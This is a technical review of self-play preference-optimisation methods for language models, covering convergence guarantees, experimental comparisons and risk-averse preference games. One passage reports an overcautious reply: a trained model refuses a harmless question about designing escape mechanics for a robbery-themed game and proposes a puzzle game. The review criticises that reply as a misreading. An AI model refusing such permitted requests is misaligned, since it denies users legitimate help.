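Zhou and colleagues prove their guarantee for step sizes η ≤ 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1), where |Y| is the number of possible responses. A language model has so many possible responses that the guarantee covers only extremely small steps. The dependence on |Y| seems avoidable, because the proof bounds the preference matrix by |Y| where its largest entry, which is at most 1, would be enough. The limit would then be 1/(β + 3), and EGPO would need about 30 steps at β = 0.1 and 300 at β = 0.01.

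Simulations on games with ten responses and random preference matrices agree with this analysis. EGPO's distance from equilibrium fell at a steady geometric rate, even at β = 0.1, where the step size was about twice what the theorem allows. Its advantage was greatest at β = 0.01, and mirror descent did about as well at larger values of β. Nash-MD levelled off before reaching the equilibrium, as expected from the shift, and online IPO did not converge geometrically even with exact gradients.

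EGPO's guarantee for noisy payoffs can also be weak. If each payoff estimate has noise variance σ², the bound on KL(π\*‖π) has an extra term of 4σ² log(3|Y|)/β, which more training does not remove. With ten responses and β = 0.1, this is 136σ². A single win-or-loss comparison has σ² = 0.25 at worst, which makes the extra term 34, far too large to be informative. Averaging 100 comparisons for each estimate reduces it to 0.34. The bound is probably pessimistic, because the extra term does not shrink with the step size, even though small steps average the noise over many updates.

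The bounds for ONPO and unpenalised mirror descent are of little use for runs as short as those in practice. They limit the duality gap, which is the highest win rate any opponent can achieve against the policy minus the policy's lowest win rate against any opponent. The gap is zero at equilibrium and never more than 1. After T iterations, the bound is 4√D/T for ONPO and 4√D/√T for mirror descent, where D is at least −log π₁(y) for any response y under the starting policy π₁. A response of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 per token makes D at least 100. ONPO's bound then falls below 1 only after 40 iterations, and mirror descent's only after 1,600.

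### Experiments with language models

The four papers test models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and differences in their experimental designs affect how strong their evidence is.

| Method tested | What the comparison holds equal | Judge in training | Judge at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | Ten epochs for each learner | 2B Gemma preference model | The same model |
| MPO | Number of prompts, with and without self-play | 2B Gemma preference model | Separate cost models and GPT-4o |
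| ONPO | Starting models | 8B Llama preference model | GPT-4 |
| RSPO | Iterations and prompts | PairRM, with 0.4B parameters | GPT-4, and PairRM in one extra test |

None of the papers' comparisons is designed to equalise computation across methods. The comparison between RSPO and its main baseline comes closest, because RSPO only adds a term to the baseline's loss. The main result tables do not report how much results vary between training runs.

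#### EGPO against five alternatives

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on the Alpaca instruction dataset to make the reference policy, then trained it with each learner on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They set β to 0.1 and limited responses to 64 tokens. To test each checkpoint, they generated ten responses to each of 100 prompts and scored them with the judge used in training.

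| Learner | Best win rate against the reference | EGPO's win rate against this learner |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.4% | – |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% | 53–56% |
| Mirror descent | 72.8% | 56–58% |
| MPO | 71.9% | 51–53% |
| Online IPO | 66.8% | 65–66% |
| Nash-MD by policy gradient | 55.2% | 74% |

Zhou and colleagues chose the two best checkpoints of each learner by win rate against the reference, and the ranges cover those two. If win rates vary by 20 points from prompt to prompt, a result on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points. An error of that size could explain EGPO's lead over MPO, but its lead over mirror descent is more convincing.

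Extra computation doesn't seem to explain EGPO's lead, even though EGPO makes two gradient calls per update. It reached 74.4% after three epochs, more than any other learner achieved in ten, so it would still be ahead if each of its epochs took twice as much computation.

The gap between the two versions of Nash-MD is 18 points, far larger than the gap between EGPO and mirror descent. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that their online-IPO implementation works better than policy gradients. But the better Nash-MD, like EGPO and mirror descent, generated training pairs at temperature 2 from the top ten tokens, while the policy-gradient version and online IPO used ordinary sampling. Some of the gap may therefore come from the more varied training pairs. The cleanest comparison is among the three learners that used the same temperature-2 sampling, where EGPO leads by about 4.5 points.

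Since the training judge also scored the test, the win rates measure how well each learner satisfied that judge. This matters in one sample, where a user asks how to design realistic escape methods for a game about robbing a convenience store. The EGPO model replies that this would be a crime with serious legal consequences, and suggests designing a puzzle game instead. Zhou and colleagues praise such replies for explaining the harm and offering a safe alternative, but many people would say this one misreads a harmless question.

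The judge's preferences also seemed slightly non-transitive. MPO did a little worse than Nash-MD against the reference but won 51% to 54% of direct comparisons with Nash-MD. Differences this small could be sampling error, so they are weak evidence that preference cycles matter for real models.

#### MPO with and without self-play

Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for three rounds on safety prompts. They measured safety with separate cost models, where a lower score means a safer response, and used GPT-4o to compare each trained model with the starting model.

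| Model | Cost, PKU-SafeRLHF | Cost, HH-Harmless | GPT-4o: win / lose / tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | – |
| Round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 52 / 22 / 27 |
| Round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 70 / 11 / 19 |
| Round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 80 / 10 / 11 |
| Same number of prompts, no self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30 / 16 / 54 |

The GPT-4o percentages are consistent with a test of 83 questions, which would give a standard error of about 4 to 5 points. The improvement from round to round is larger than that, and it appears in scores from judges that were not used in training.

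Wang and colleagues conclude that self-play is necessary because a model trained against a fixed opponent overfits to it. Their results also allow the simpler explanation that replacing the reference each round lets the policy move further from its starting point under the same penalty. A separate test found that a fixed reference gave worse results. A fair control would be a run with a fixed reference and a smaller β.

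In a broader test, Llama-3-8B trained for four rounds on 30,000 general prompts. Its average on six benchmarks with fixed answers rose from 33.2 to 34.0. Scores on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, rose by 2.8 points, but scores on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, fell by 1.5.

#### ONPO against INPO and SPPO

Zhang and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. For each prompt the model generated eight responses, and a tournament between them picked a winner and a loser for the loss. They compared ONPO with iterated DPO, INPO and self-play preference optimisation (SPPO). SPPO is mirror descent without a reference penalty, and it fits each response's log-ratio to its estimated win rate:

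$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\eta\Big(\hat p(y\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12\Big)\right)^2\right].$$

Arena-Hard compares answers the same way AlpacaEval does, with GPT-4 as the judge in both. The AlpacaEval figures are again corrected for length.

| Learner | Mistral: AlpacaEval | Mistral: Arena-Hard | Llama: AlpacaEval | Llama: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated DPO | 32.0% | 22.2% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
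| SPPO | 33.1% | 24.5% | 38.5% | 32.9% |
| INPO | 35.3% | 25.3% | 44.2% | 37.0% |
| ONPO | 42.8% | 29.7% | 48.6% | 36.4% |

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which puts its sampling error at about 2 points at most, so the 7.5-point lead over INPO on Mistral is probably not due only to the choice of prompts. On Llama, the lead is 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, but INPO is slightly ahead on Arena-Hard.

Zhang and colleagues link these gains to ONPO's better convergence rate, but their experiments are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires a step size of at most 1/2, and they used values between 67 and 200. It also covers the average policy, while they tested the final one. The loss assumes random pairs from the current policy, but the tournament selects extremes.

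An extra step may explain part of the result. ONPO's final policy takes two steps with the last payoffs, one to update the auxiliary policy and one to look ahead, so it has moved one step further than mirror descent would after the same number of iterations. It also lacks INPO's pull towards the reference. Zhang and colleagues showed that ONPO beat the best baseline at every step size they tried. Giving INPO an extra pass over the last dataset would test whether optimism itself helps.

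### Which divergence to use in self-play

The KL penalty in these learners uses KL(π‖π_ref), often called the reverse KL divergence. Tang and colleagues ask whether another divergence works better. Their method, RSPO, adds a penalty λR(π, π_ref) to the SPPO loss, where R can be any of several divergences. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), is large when the policy stops giving responses that the reference gives. The chi-squared divergence penalises large probability ratios much more heavily than KL does.

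The final policy provably converges to the equilibrium of the game with penalty R, provided that the step size is no greater than the penalty strength and R curves at least as strongly as the negative entropy. Reverse KL meets the curvature condition, as does a suitable combination of reverse and forward KL, but forward KL alone does not.

In the main experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct trained for three iterations, using a third of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts in each. For each prompt, the model generated five responses and PairRM compared them. Five responses are few for estimating win rates, since Zhang and colleagues calculate that estimating one response's win rate to within 0.1 takes more than 100 comparisons. The table shows AlpacaEval results after the third iteration. Self-BLEU measures the overlap between 16 responses to the same prompt, so a lower value means more variety.

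| Penalty (strength) | Win rate corrected for length | Raw win rate | Average length | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.5% | 31.0% | 2,163 | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared (0.1) | 30.0% | – | – | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL (0.5) | 34.2% | – | – | 0.691 |
| Reverse KL (0.5) and forward KL (0.01) | 32.2% | 36.8% | 2,411 | – |
| Reverse KL (0.5) and forward KL (0.1) | 35.4% | 38.3% | 2,286 | 0.714 |

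A stronger reverse KL penalty raised the raw win rate and made responses longer. A stronger chi-squared penalty also made them longer. A stronger forward KL penalty made them shorter but lowered the raw win rate when Tang and colleagues used it alone, so they combined forward and reverse KL to get the higher win rate with less of the extra length. On Llama-3-8B, the forward KL penalty shortened responses only slightly, and reverse KL alone worked better.

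The increase in length is puzzling. The Mistral model's responses averaged 1,676 in length before training, so a stronger pull towards that model should shorten them. Tang and colleagues attribute the higher win rate to reverse KL tending to concentrate on the main peaks of a distribution, but this doesn't explain the length. The gain in variety is easier to understand, because reverse KL contains an entropy bonus that SPPO lacks.

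The forward KL penalty in these runs is also a rough approximation. Tang and colleagues estimate it from the ratio π_ref/π on the policy's own responses, and clip its gradient at 10 to keep training stable. For responses of several hundred tokens, this ratio is often either close to zero or enormous once the policy has moved away from the reference. The penalty's measured effect on length may therefore be partly due to the estimator.

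The evidence supports using some kind of penalty more strongly than it supports any particular one. When Tang and colleagues ran SPPO for nine iterations, its length-corrected win rate peaked at 29.2% in the third and fell to 24.5% by the ninth, while average length grew to 3,402. Longer training therefore doesn't make up for the lack of a penalty. However, they tuned the penalty's type and strength on AlpacaEval itself, so the 35.4% is somewhat optimistic.

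PairRM, the training judge, preferred RSPO to SPPO 57% of the time. It rated RSPO level with SimPO, an offline method that scored 32.1% on AlpacaEval, although GPT-4 favoured RSPO. RSPO also raised the length-corrected win rate from 38.8% to 43.7% for Llama-3-8B and from 50.5% to 51.8% for Gemma-2-2B. With an 8-billion-parameter preference model in place of PairRM, Tang and colleagues report an improvement of only 0.44 points. This suggests that the penalty helps mainly by limiting how far a policy can exploit a weak judge's mistakes.

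## What changes when the players of a preference game are risk-averse?

In an ordinary preference game, each player values a response by its average win rate against the opponent's policy. A risk-averse player gives extra weight to the opposing responses that beat it. This shifts the equilibrium towards responses that do reasonably well against everything, over those that beat some opponents easily but lose badly to others. Horwitz and colleagues worked out the theory of such games for language models. One policy can still train against itself, but risk aversion can create several equilibria or prevent training from converging. The published guarantees also cover less than they appear to.

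### The equilibrium's origin in game theory

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, started from two findings about how people play games. People choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always, and they prefer options with more certain outcomes. The risk-averse quantal response equilibrium combines both. Player i, with payoff R_i, has the cost

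$$f_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\sum_{a}\pi_i(a)\;\rho_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big(R_i(a,a_{-i})\big),$$

where ρ is a convex risk measure. Each player assesses the risk of each of its own actions a, given the random choices a₋ᵢ of the others, and averages over its own actions afterwards. A regularising term such as entropy keeps it from always playing the single best action.

Mazumdar and colleagues mainly wanted to make equilibria easier to compute. Finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, even with two players. They proved that a risk-averse equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time for suitable degrees of risk aversion and imperfect rationality, whatever the payoffs. In 13 two-player games from laboratory experiments, parameters in this tractable range reproduced people's average choices to within 1%, although this is a mild test because each player has two adjustable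 parameters.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz et al., 2026) extends the idea to games with many steps and large state spaces. It treats the risk from opponents' actions separately from environmental risk, because opponents change their behaviour during learning and the environment does not. In preference tuning, prompts and judges belong to the environment, while the opponent changes with the policy.

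### Risk-adjusted win rates

Horwitz and colleagues replace the average win rate of a response y against an opponent policy μ with a risk-adjusted one:

$$(P_{\mathcal R}\,\mu)_y = U_{y''\sim\mu}\big[\,p(y\succ y'')\,\big].$$

U can be the entropic value, CVaR or another convex risk measure, read as a value so that higher is better. The equilibrium equation keeps its form:

$$\theta^*=\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{P_{\mathcal R}\,\pi_{\theta^*}}{\beta}.$$

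The matching loss is the generalised IPO loss with new targets. With h(y) for log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)), it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(y,y')\sim\rho}\Big[\Big(h(y)-h(y')-\tfrac1\beta\big[(P_{\mathcal R}\mu)_y-(P_{\mathcal R}\mu)_{y'}\big]\Big)^2\Big],$$

where ρ now stands for the distribution that supplies the pairs. If μ stays fixed during the gradient computation, the gradient is

$$2\,\Sigma(\rho)\,\big(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}-P_{\mathcal R}\mu/\beta\big).$$

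The matrix Σ(ρ) depends only on which pairs the learner compares. The bracket is zero when the policy is the best reply to μ. Mirror descent and extragradient can therefore use the new loss without other changes. However, they need several opposing responses for each estimate, because spread can't be estimated from a single comparison.

Risk over opponents has no effect when a prompt has only two possible responses, and starts to matter with a third. Suppose there are two responses, and y beats y′ with probability ½ + x. When the opponent answers y, the payoffs of y and y′ are ½ and ½ − x. When the opponent answers y′, they are ½ + x and ½. The payoff of y is higher by exactly x in both cases, so by translation invariance its risk-adjusted value is also higher by x.

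### Four places for risk

Risk aversion over judges or opponents changes the equilibrium because it changes the target in the loss. Risk aversion over prompts or sampled pairs only reweights the squared errors, which are all zero at equilibrium, so the equilibrium stays the same.

Aversion to risk across judges can reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose one response wins 90% of the time with four fifths of the judges and 10% with the rest, while another wins 70% with everyone. The averages are 74% and 70%, so a risk-neutral method ranks the first response higher. An entropic risk measure over the two groups with λ = 5 gives 41% and 70%, so it ranks the second higher. The groups could be annotators, user populations or categories of harm.

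Horwitz and colleagues use the same symbol for all four measures, but the ones applied to the error need the opposite sign, because low values are bad for the win rate but good for the error. Averaging the lowest win rates would make the policy cautious about opponents, but averaging the lowest errors would concentrate training on the prompts the model already fits best.

The claim that risk over pairs does not change the equilibrium also depends on exact targets. In practice, a target may be a single vote of 0 or 1. If 80% of the votes on a pair are 1, a prediction of 0.8 minimises the average squared error, but a prediction of 0.5 minimises the worst squared error. Applying risk aversion to these errors therefore changes the result by pulling predictions towards 0.5.

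When a developer applies risk measures to both judges and opponents, the order matters. Horwitz and colleagues say that the two orders give the same result if at least one measure is an ordinary average, but that is not true in general. Suppose there are two equal groups of judges and two equally likely opponents. The first group prefers the model's response 90% of the time against opponent 1 and 10% against opponent 2, and the second group has the reverse preferences. If the developer averages over judges and takes the worst case over opponents, the result is 50% when the averaging comes first and 10% when the worst case comes first.

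- Taking the worst opponent within each group first gives 10% for both groups, and the average is 10%.
- Averaging the groups first gives 50% against each opponent, and the worst case is 50%.

The first order protects each group from its own worst comparison. The second lets one group's satisfaction make up for the other's dissatisfaction.

### A game with a safe response

Suppose three responses beat each other in a cycle with probability 0.9, and a fourth response, D, ties with all of them:

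$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.9&0.1&0.5\\0.1&0.5&0.9&0.5\\0.9&0.1&0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5&0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

A, B and C might be three bold styles of answer and D a plain one. The reference policy assigns each a probability of 25%, and β = 0.1. Every response wins half the time on average against a uniform opponent, so the risk-neutral equilibrium also assigns each 25%.

Now let both players use entropic risk with λ = 5. Write s for the share of each cyclic response and d = 1 − 3s for the share of D. Response A meets B with probability s and wins 90% of the time, and it meets C with probability s and wins 10% of the time. Otherwise it meets A or D and wins half the time. Its value is therefore

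$$U(A)=-\tfrac15\log\!\big[(1-2s)e^{-2.5}+s\,e^{-4.5}+s\,e^{-0.5}\big]=0.5-0.2\log(1+5.52\,s).$$

D always wins half the time, so U(D) = 0.5. The equilibrium equation sets the odds of D over A:

$$\frac{d}{s}=\exp\!\left(\frac{U(D)-U(A)}{0.1}\right)=(1+5.52\,s)^2.$$

Substituting d = 1 − 3s leaves one equation in s:

$$3s+s\,(1+5.52\,s)^2=1.$$

At s = 0.155 the left side is 0.465 + 0.534 = 0.999, close enough to 1. Each cyclic response has a share of about 15.5%, and D has about 53%. Comparing the equations for A, B and C shows that their shares must be equal.

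If a player starts from the reference policy and repeatedly switches to the best reply, D's share goes from 25% to 65%, 47%, 56% and then 52%. The first reply overshoots because D is most attractive when the bold responses are common. Once they become rare, a bold response is less likely to face another one, so it carries less risk.

| Risk measure over opponents | Share of A, B and C, each | Share of D | Self-play match-ups decided 90 to 10 |
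|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 25% | 38% |
| Entropic, λ = 1 | 22.6% | 32% | 31% |
| Entropic, λ = 5 | 15.5% | 53% | 14% |
| Entropic, λ = 10 | 10.5% | 69% | 7% |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 11.2% | 67% | 7% |
| Worst case | 1.7% | 95% | 0.2% |

All six policies win half the time on average against any opponent, so risk aversion doesn't lower the average win rate here. This depends on D being a true tie. If D wins only 45% of the time against each of the others, its share is 17% in the risk-neutral policy and 47% in the policy at λ = 5. The λ = 5 policy then wins 48.5% of its comparisons with the risk-neutral one, so it trades 1.5 points of average win rate for fewer heavy defeats.

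### Why one policy can still play itself

In the risk-neutral game, the two players' win rates sum to one. When both players are risk-averse, their values can sum to less than one, but never to more, because both mark down the same uncertainty. For example, if a fair coin decides which player is certain to win, CVaR with α = 0.25 gives both players a value of 0.

Even so, the two players still rank responses identically. Horwitz and colleagues write player 2's payoff as minus player 1's chance of winning. For a response a facing an opponent y′ drawn from μ, translation invariance gives

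$$U\big[-p(y'\succ a)\big]=U\big[p(a\succ y')-1\big]=U\big[p(a\succ y')\big]-1.$$

This is player 1's value for the same response, minus one. The constant doesn't affect the policy, so both players have the same best reply to any given opponent. The best reply also varies continuously with the opponent, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some policy is the best reply to itself. The game is in equilibrium when both players use that policy, so the developer has to train only one model.

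This is better called symmetry, because the values still don't have a constant sum. Horwitz and colleagues describe it as a constant-sum structure that remains in the operators. Their argument needs translation invariance only because of how they write player 2's payoff. If player 2's payoff is its own win probability, the two players' values are identical from the start.

Symmetry requires both players to use the same risk measure and the judge's probabilities p(y ≻ y′) and p(y′ ≻ y) to sum to one. An automatic judge that favours whichever answer comes first violates the second condition unless the developer averages over both orders. Without symmetry, training needs two separate policies.

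They also claim in their self-play theorem that the equilibrium is unique for every positive β, but in the proof they assume uniqueness and use it to show that the two players' policies are equal. Without this assumption, an equilibrium still exists and self-play still works, but there can be more than one equilibrium.

### Errors of sign

Several formulas in this literature have the wrong sign. Horwitz and colleagues define a convex risk measure in a way that no function can satisfy, and Gonzales and colleagues use the same definition. Mazumdar and colleagues give a consistent definition, in which adding a guaranteed amount to the payoff lowers the risk by that amount. The self-play argument works under either consistent sign convention.

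Horwitz and colleagues use the coin example with "any" tail fraction α, but their values hold only for α up to one half. At α = 0.75, each player's value is one third and the sum is two thirds. The example still supports their point because the sum is below one for every α below 1.

The paper's theorem on learning from a fixed dataset contains a more consequential error. It defines a risk measure as the *largest* average payoff over a set of allowed reweightings. When the payoff is a preference probability, this assumes that the opponent will tend to give the responses that are easiest to beat. A cautious measure takes the smallest average instead. In the four-response game at λ = 5, the correct sign of the entropic measure raises D's share from 25% to 53%, while the reversed sign would cut it to 4%. The paper's appendix has a separate section on robust and optimistic signs for safety categories,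 and anyone implementing the method should check which sign the code uses.

The analysis of two separately trained players contains a related error. It gives player 2 the value −U[p] instead of U[−p]. For the fair coin, −U[p] is 0 and U[−p] is −1, so using −U[p] makes player 2 risk-seeking. The self-play results correctly use U[−p].

### How much risk aversion the guarantee allows

The learners look for a policy at which

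$$F_{\mathcal R}(\theta)=\beta(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})-P_{\mathcal R}\,\pi_\theta$$

is zero. Convergence is easy to prove if F is strongly monotone, which roughly means that it always points away from the equilibrium, so that a small step in the opposite direction gets closer. The KL penalty pushes F towards this. Risk aversion can work against it when popularity feeds on itself, that is, when shifting probability towards some responses also raises their value relative to the others. Horwitz and colleagues measure the strongest such effect by

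$$\bar\lambda=\max_{\pi,\;\xi}\;\xi^\top J(\pi)\,\xi .$$

J(π) is the derivative of the risk-adjusted win rates with respect to the opponent's policy, and ξ is a unit-length shift of probability whose entries sum to zero. λ̄, which is different from the risk aversion λ, measures the distortion of the game. It is zero in the risk-neutral game because p(y ≻ y′) and p(y′ ≻ y) move in opposite directions and their effects cancel.

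If β − 2λ̄ > 0, the game has one equilibrium, and extragradient with step size η reduces the error by a factor of about 1 − η(β − 2λ̄) per step. If the opponent uses only two responses, shifting probability between them leaves the gap in their values unchanged, so λ̄ is at least zero. This rules out the favourable case that Horwitz and colleagues also describe, in which λ̄ is negative and risk speeds up convergence.

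The condition allows very little risk aversion in the four-response game. For small λ, Horwitz and colleagues estimate λ̄ as λ times a quarter of the squared spread, where the spread is the largest gap between two responses' average win rates under any opponent policy. The spread here is 0.8, since an opponent who always answers A loses to C 90% of the time and to B 10% of the time. With β = 0.1, their estimate permits λ up to about 0.31. But the estimate omits a term. The entropic value is roughly the mean minus λ/2 times the variance, and the derivative of the variance includes squared win-rate differences that don't cancel. Including this term raises λ̄ to about 0.24λ and lowers the limit on λ to about 0.21.

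At λ = 5, λ̄ is at least 4.7. The worst case occurs when the opponent nearly always answers B. Response A then scores very well and is at risk only from C, so a small shift from C to A raises A's value sharply. β would have to exceed 9.4 to satisfy the condition. The tuned policy could then change the reference policy's odds between any two responses by no more than 9%, so the guarantee would cover only a model that had barely changed.

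For CVaR, Horwitz and colleagues give a bound that vanishes as α approaches 1 and would allow any α above 0.93 in this game. They assert the last step of the proof without deriving it, and the bound fails when the opponent nearly always gives the same answer. CVaR with α = 0.99 leaves out good outcomes with a probability below 1% but still counts bad outcomes that are just as rare. This asymmetry doesn't fade as α approaches 1. In the four-response game, λ̄ is at least 0.2 for every α below 1, so the condition requires β above 0.4.

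### Beyond the guarantee

Mirror descent can converge even when λ̄ exceeds β/2, the point beyond which Horwitz and colleagues expect cycling to be generally unavoidable. The four-response game, with β = 0.1 and λ = 5, is far beyond this limit but has a single self-play equilibrium, and mirror descent started nearby converges to it for step sizes up to about 7.7. The repeated best replies in the example are equivalent to a step size of 10. They converged only because A, B and C started exactly equal, and a tiny difference between them would grow by about 15% per round.

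Training can fail to settle in other games, though. If D is removed, only the cycle remains, and the equilibrium gives each remaining response a probability of one third at every level of risk aversion. With risk-neutral players, mirror descent reaches this equilibrium for any positive β if the steps are small enough. At λ = 5, it does so only if β is above about 0.065. Below that, the policy spirals outwards and keeps cycling, and extragradient's look-ahead doesn't prevent this when the steps are small.

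Risk aversion can also produce several equilibria. Suppose there are two styles of answer with two responses each. Responses in the same style tie. Each response beats one response in the opposite style 90% of the time and loses to the other one 90% of the time. All four responses have the same average win rate, so the risk-neutral equilibrium with a uniform reference plays each one 25% of the time.

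For a risk-averse player, a response is safe against its own style and a gamble against the other. A style therefore becomes more attractive as it becomes more common. If the first style has share g, with each style's share split equally between its two responses, the equilibrium equation at β = 0.1 and λ = 5 is

$$\frac{g}{1-g}=\left(\frac{(1-g)+g\cosh 2}{g+(1-g)\cosh 2}\right)^{2},\qquad \cosh 2\approx 3.76 .$$

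The equation has three solutions: 16%, 50% and 84%. The even split is unstable, so a small chance difference early in training decides which style dominates, even though judges have no preference between them. This dominance is hard to reverse because the less common style is riskier once most opponents use the other.

This happens for λ between about 3.2 and 8.9 at β = 0.1, and stronger risk aversion removes it. More generally, the entropic best reply to an opponent policy μ is

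$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,e^{-\lambda\,p(y\succ y')}\right)^{-1/(\lambda\beta)}.$$

The sum mixes the opponent's probabilities with positive weights. By Birkhoff's theorem on positive matrices, this mixing always brings two different policies closer together when distance is measured by the ratios of their probabilities. The exponent multiplies that distance by 1/(λβ), which does not increase it if λβ is at least 1. In that case there is exactly one equilibrium for any preferences, and even repeated best replies converge to it.

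With β = 0.1, this guarantee applies only if λ is at least 10. Horwitz and colleagues used values of 5 and 10 in their experiments. Values of λ between the two guarantees' thresholds can still work well, as in the four-response game, but whether they do depends on the preferences.

The result fits the finding of Mazumdar and colleagues that enough risk aversion and enough imperfect rationality make equilibria tractable in every game. It is also compatible with the condition β − 2λ̄ > 0, which favours low risk aversion. A nearly risk-neutral player keeps the cancellation that makes ordinary preference games easy, while an extremely cautious player considers only the worst opposing response and so hardly reacts to changes in the opponent's policy. Difficulties arise in between, where a player is cautious enough to lose the cancellation but still reacts strongly to how common each response is.

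## Can risk be estimated from a few samples or a fixed dataset?

The equilibrium equations treat each response's risk-adjusted win rate as known. In practice, a learner has only a few opposing responses to each prompt, or a set of previously collected comparisons. Errors in estimating an ordinary average from small batches cancel over many batches, but errors in estimating a risk measure usually don't, and with few samples they make responses look safer than they are.

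### Why small samples look safe

The usual method puts a sample average into the entropic formula. For m sampled payoffs X₁, …, X_m, this plug-in estimate is

$$\hat U = -\frac1\lambda\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e^{-\lambda X_i}\Big).$$

The average inside the logarithm is correct on average, but −log is convex. A batch with too few difficult opponents therefore raises the estimate by more than a batch with too many lowers it, and the mean estimate ends up above the true value. This is Jensen's inequality. With g = exp(−λX), the bias is roughly

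$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{2\lambda m\,\mathbb{E}[g]^2}.$$

Response B from the earlier example has a payoff of 1.0 against half of its opponents and 0.2 against the rest, so its entropic value is 0.335 at λ = 5. With eight sampled opponents, the formula gives a bias of 0.012. The exact bias, calculated over every possible batch, is 0.015. One batch in 256 contains no difficult opponents, and in that case the estimate for B is 1.0.

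| Sampled opponents | Average estimate for B | Exact bias | Bias from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.265 | 0.093 |
| 4 | 0.381 | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| 8 | 0.350 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| 16 | 0.341 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

With one sample, the logarithm cancels the exponential, so the estimate equals the payoff. The mean of this estimate is B's ordinary win rate, so the learner is risk-neutral whatever value of λ the developer chose.

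More training steps average out the noise but don't remove the bias, because the average error is the same at every step. Training therefore settles on the policy that would be right if B were worth 0.350. In the A/B example with β = 0.1, that policy gives the steady response A a probability of 92.4% instead of 93.4%. Only a larger batch or a correction reduces the bias.

One percentage point hardly matters, but rare failures can cause a much larger error. The earlier response whose payoff drops from 1 to 0 in one case in a thousand has an entropic value of 0.69 at λ = 10. More than 99% of batches of eight contain no failure and give an estimate of 1.0, so the average estimate is 0.99. With β = 0.1, overestimating the value by 0.3 makes the response's odds about 20 times too high.

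Sadana and colleagues studied the same problem in insurance. They simulated losses from a gamma distribution and found that highly risk-averse insurers still considerably underestimated their risk with 500 samples. The bias formula is useless in that case, giving a bias of about 100,000 at the highest risk aversion they tried, where the true entropic risk is 3.3.

They correct the estimate by simulation. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to the data, draw many artificial datasets from it, and measure how far the plug-in estimates fall short of the fitted distribution's exact risk. They then add the median shortfall to the original estimate. Resampling the observed data corrects too little, because it can't produce a loss larger than the largest one in the data. An ordinary maximum-likelihood fit was also inadequate, so they either fit the mixture to reproduce the distribution of the risk estimates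 or reserve one of its components for the tail. Both methods depend on an assumption about the unobserved part of the tail.

Sadana and colleagues use the corrected estimates to choose between insurance contracts. A developer could choose between checkpoints in a similar way, though a Gaussian mixture fits win rates poorly because they must lie between 0 and 1.

### Tracking the bias during training

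Horwitz and colleagues instead correct the bias while the policy trains. Their learner keeps a running estimate ξ of how much the plug-in formula overstates each response's value. After each batch it updates

$$\xi \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\xi + \gamma\,\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(g)}{2\lambda m\,\hat g^{\,2}},$$

where ĝ and the variance come from the batch that the learner has already drawn, so the correction needs no extra samples. The policy then takes its extragradient step using Û − ξ. The tracker's step size γ is much larger than the policy's step size η, so the correction can keep up with the policy. Horwitz and colleagues call this a Stackelberg game, in which the policy leads and the tracker follows.

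The paper gives the correction for the gradient, where the payoffs have a minus sign, but does not flip the sign of the bias estimate to match. Implementing the formula as printed would double the bias.

For response B, the correction averages 0.015 over all batches of eight, which is almost exactly the bias. For the response that fails once in a thousand cases, the average correction is only 0.0003, while the bias is 0.31. A batch without a failure has zero variance, so its estimated bias is also zero.

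The table compares theoretical bounds on the squared distance between the policy and equilibrium after long training. It gives the order of each term in the bound.

| Source of error | Without tracker | With tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1/m | 1/m² |
| Noise in the payoffs | η/m | η/m |
| Tracker lagging behind the policy | – | η/γ |
| Noise in the tracker | – | √γ/m^1.5 |

Horwitz and colleagues claim that setting η proportional to γ/m reduces the corrected total to order 1/m^1.5. But that choice leaves the lag term η/γ at order 1/m, no better than before. Reaching 1/m^1.5 requires a smaller policy step, proportional to γ/m^1.5, which slows training. If the step sizes shrink over time in the right proportion, the lag and the noise disappear and only the 1/m² term remains. These results all assume the strong monotonicity condition, β > 2λ̄, which allows little risk aversion.

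The mirror-descent version takes one step per iteration and has a fifth error term, proportional to η, which a larger batch doesn't reduce. This term seems to come from the proof, which replaces the gradient at each step with its largest possible value in the region where the policy can move. With exact payoffs and small enough steps, mirror descent converges to a strongly monotone equilibrium, so the error need not remain.

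Horwitz and colleagues tested the tracker in a simulated game with Bradley-Terry preferences and entropic risk. With a batch size of m = 15, plain extragradient levelled off at a squared error of about 10⁻⁴. In the text, they report an error of 2 × 10⁻⁶ with the tracker, a 50-fold improvement, but in the figure caption they put the improvement at roughly 100-fold. The advantage had almost disappeared by m = 130, and at the largest batch sizes the tracker's own noise made it slightly worse than plain extragradient.

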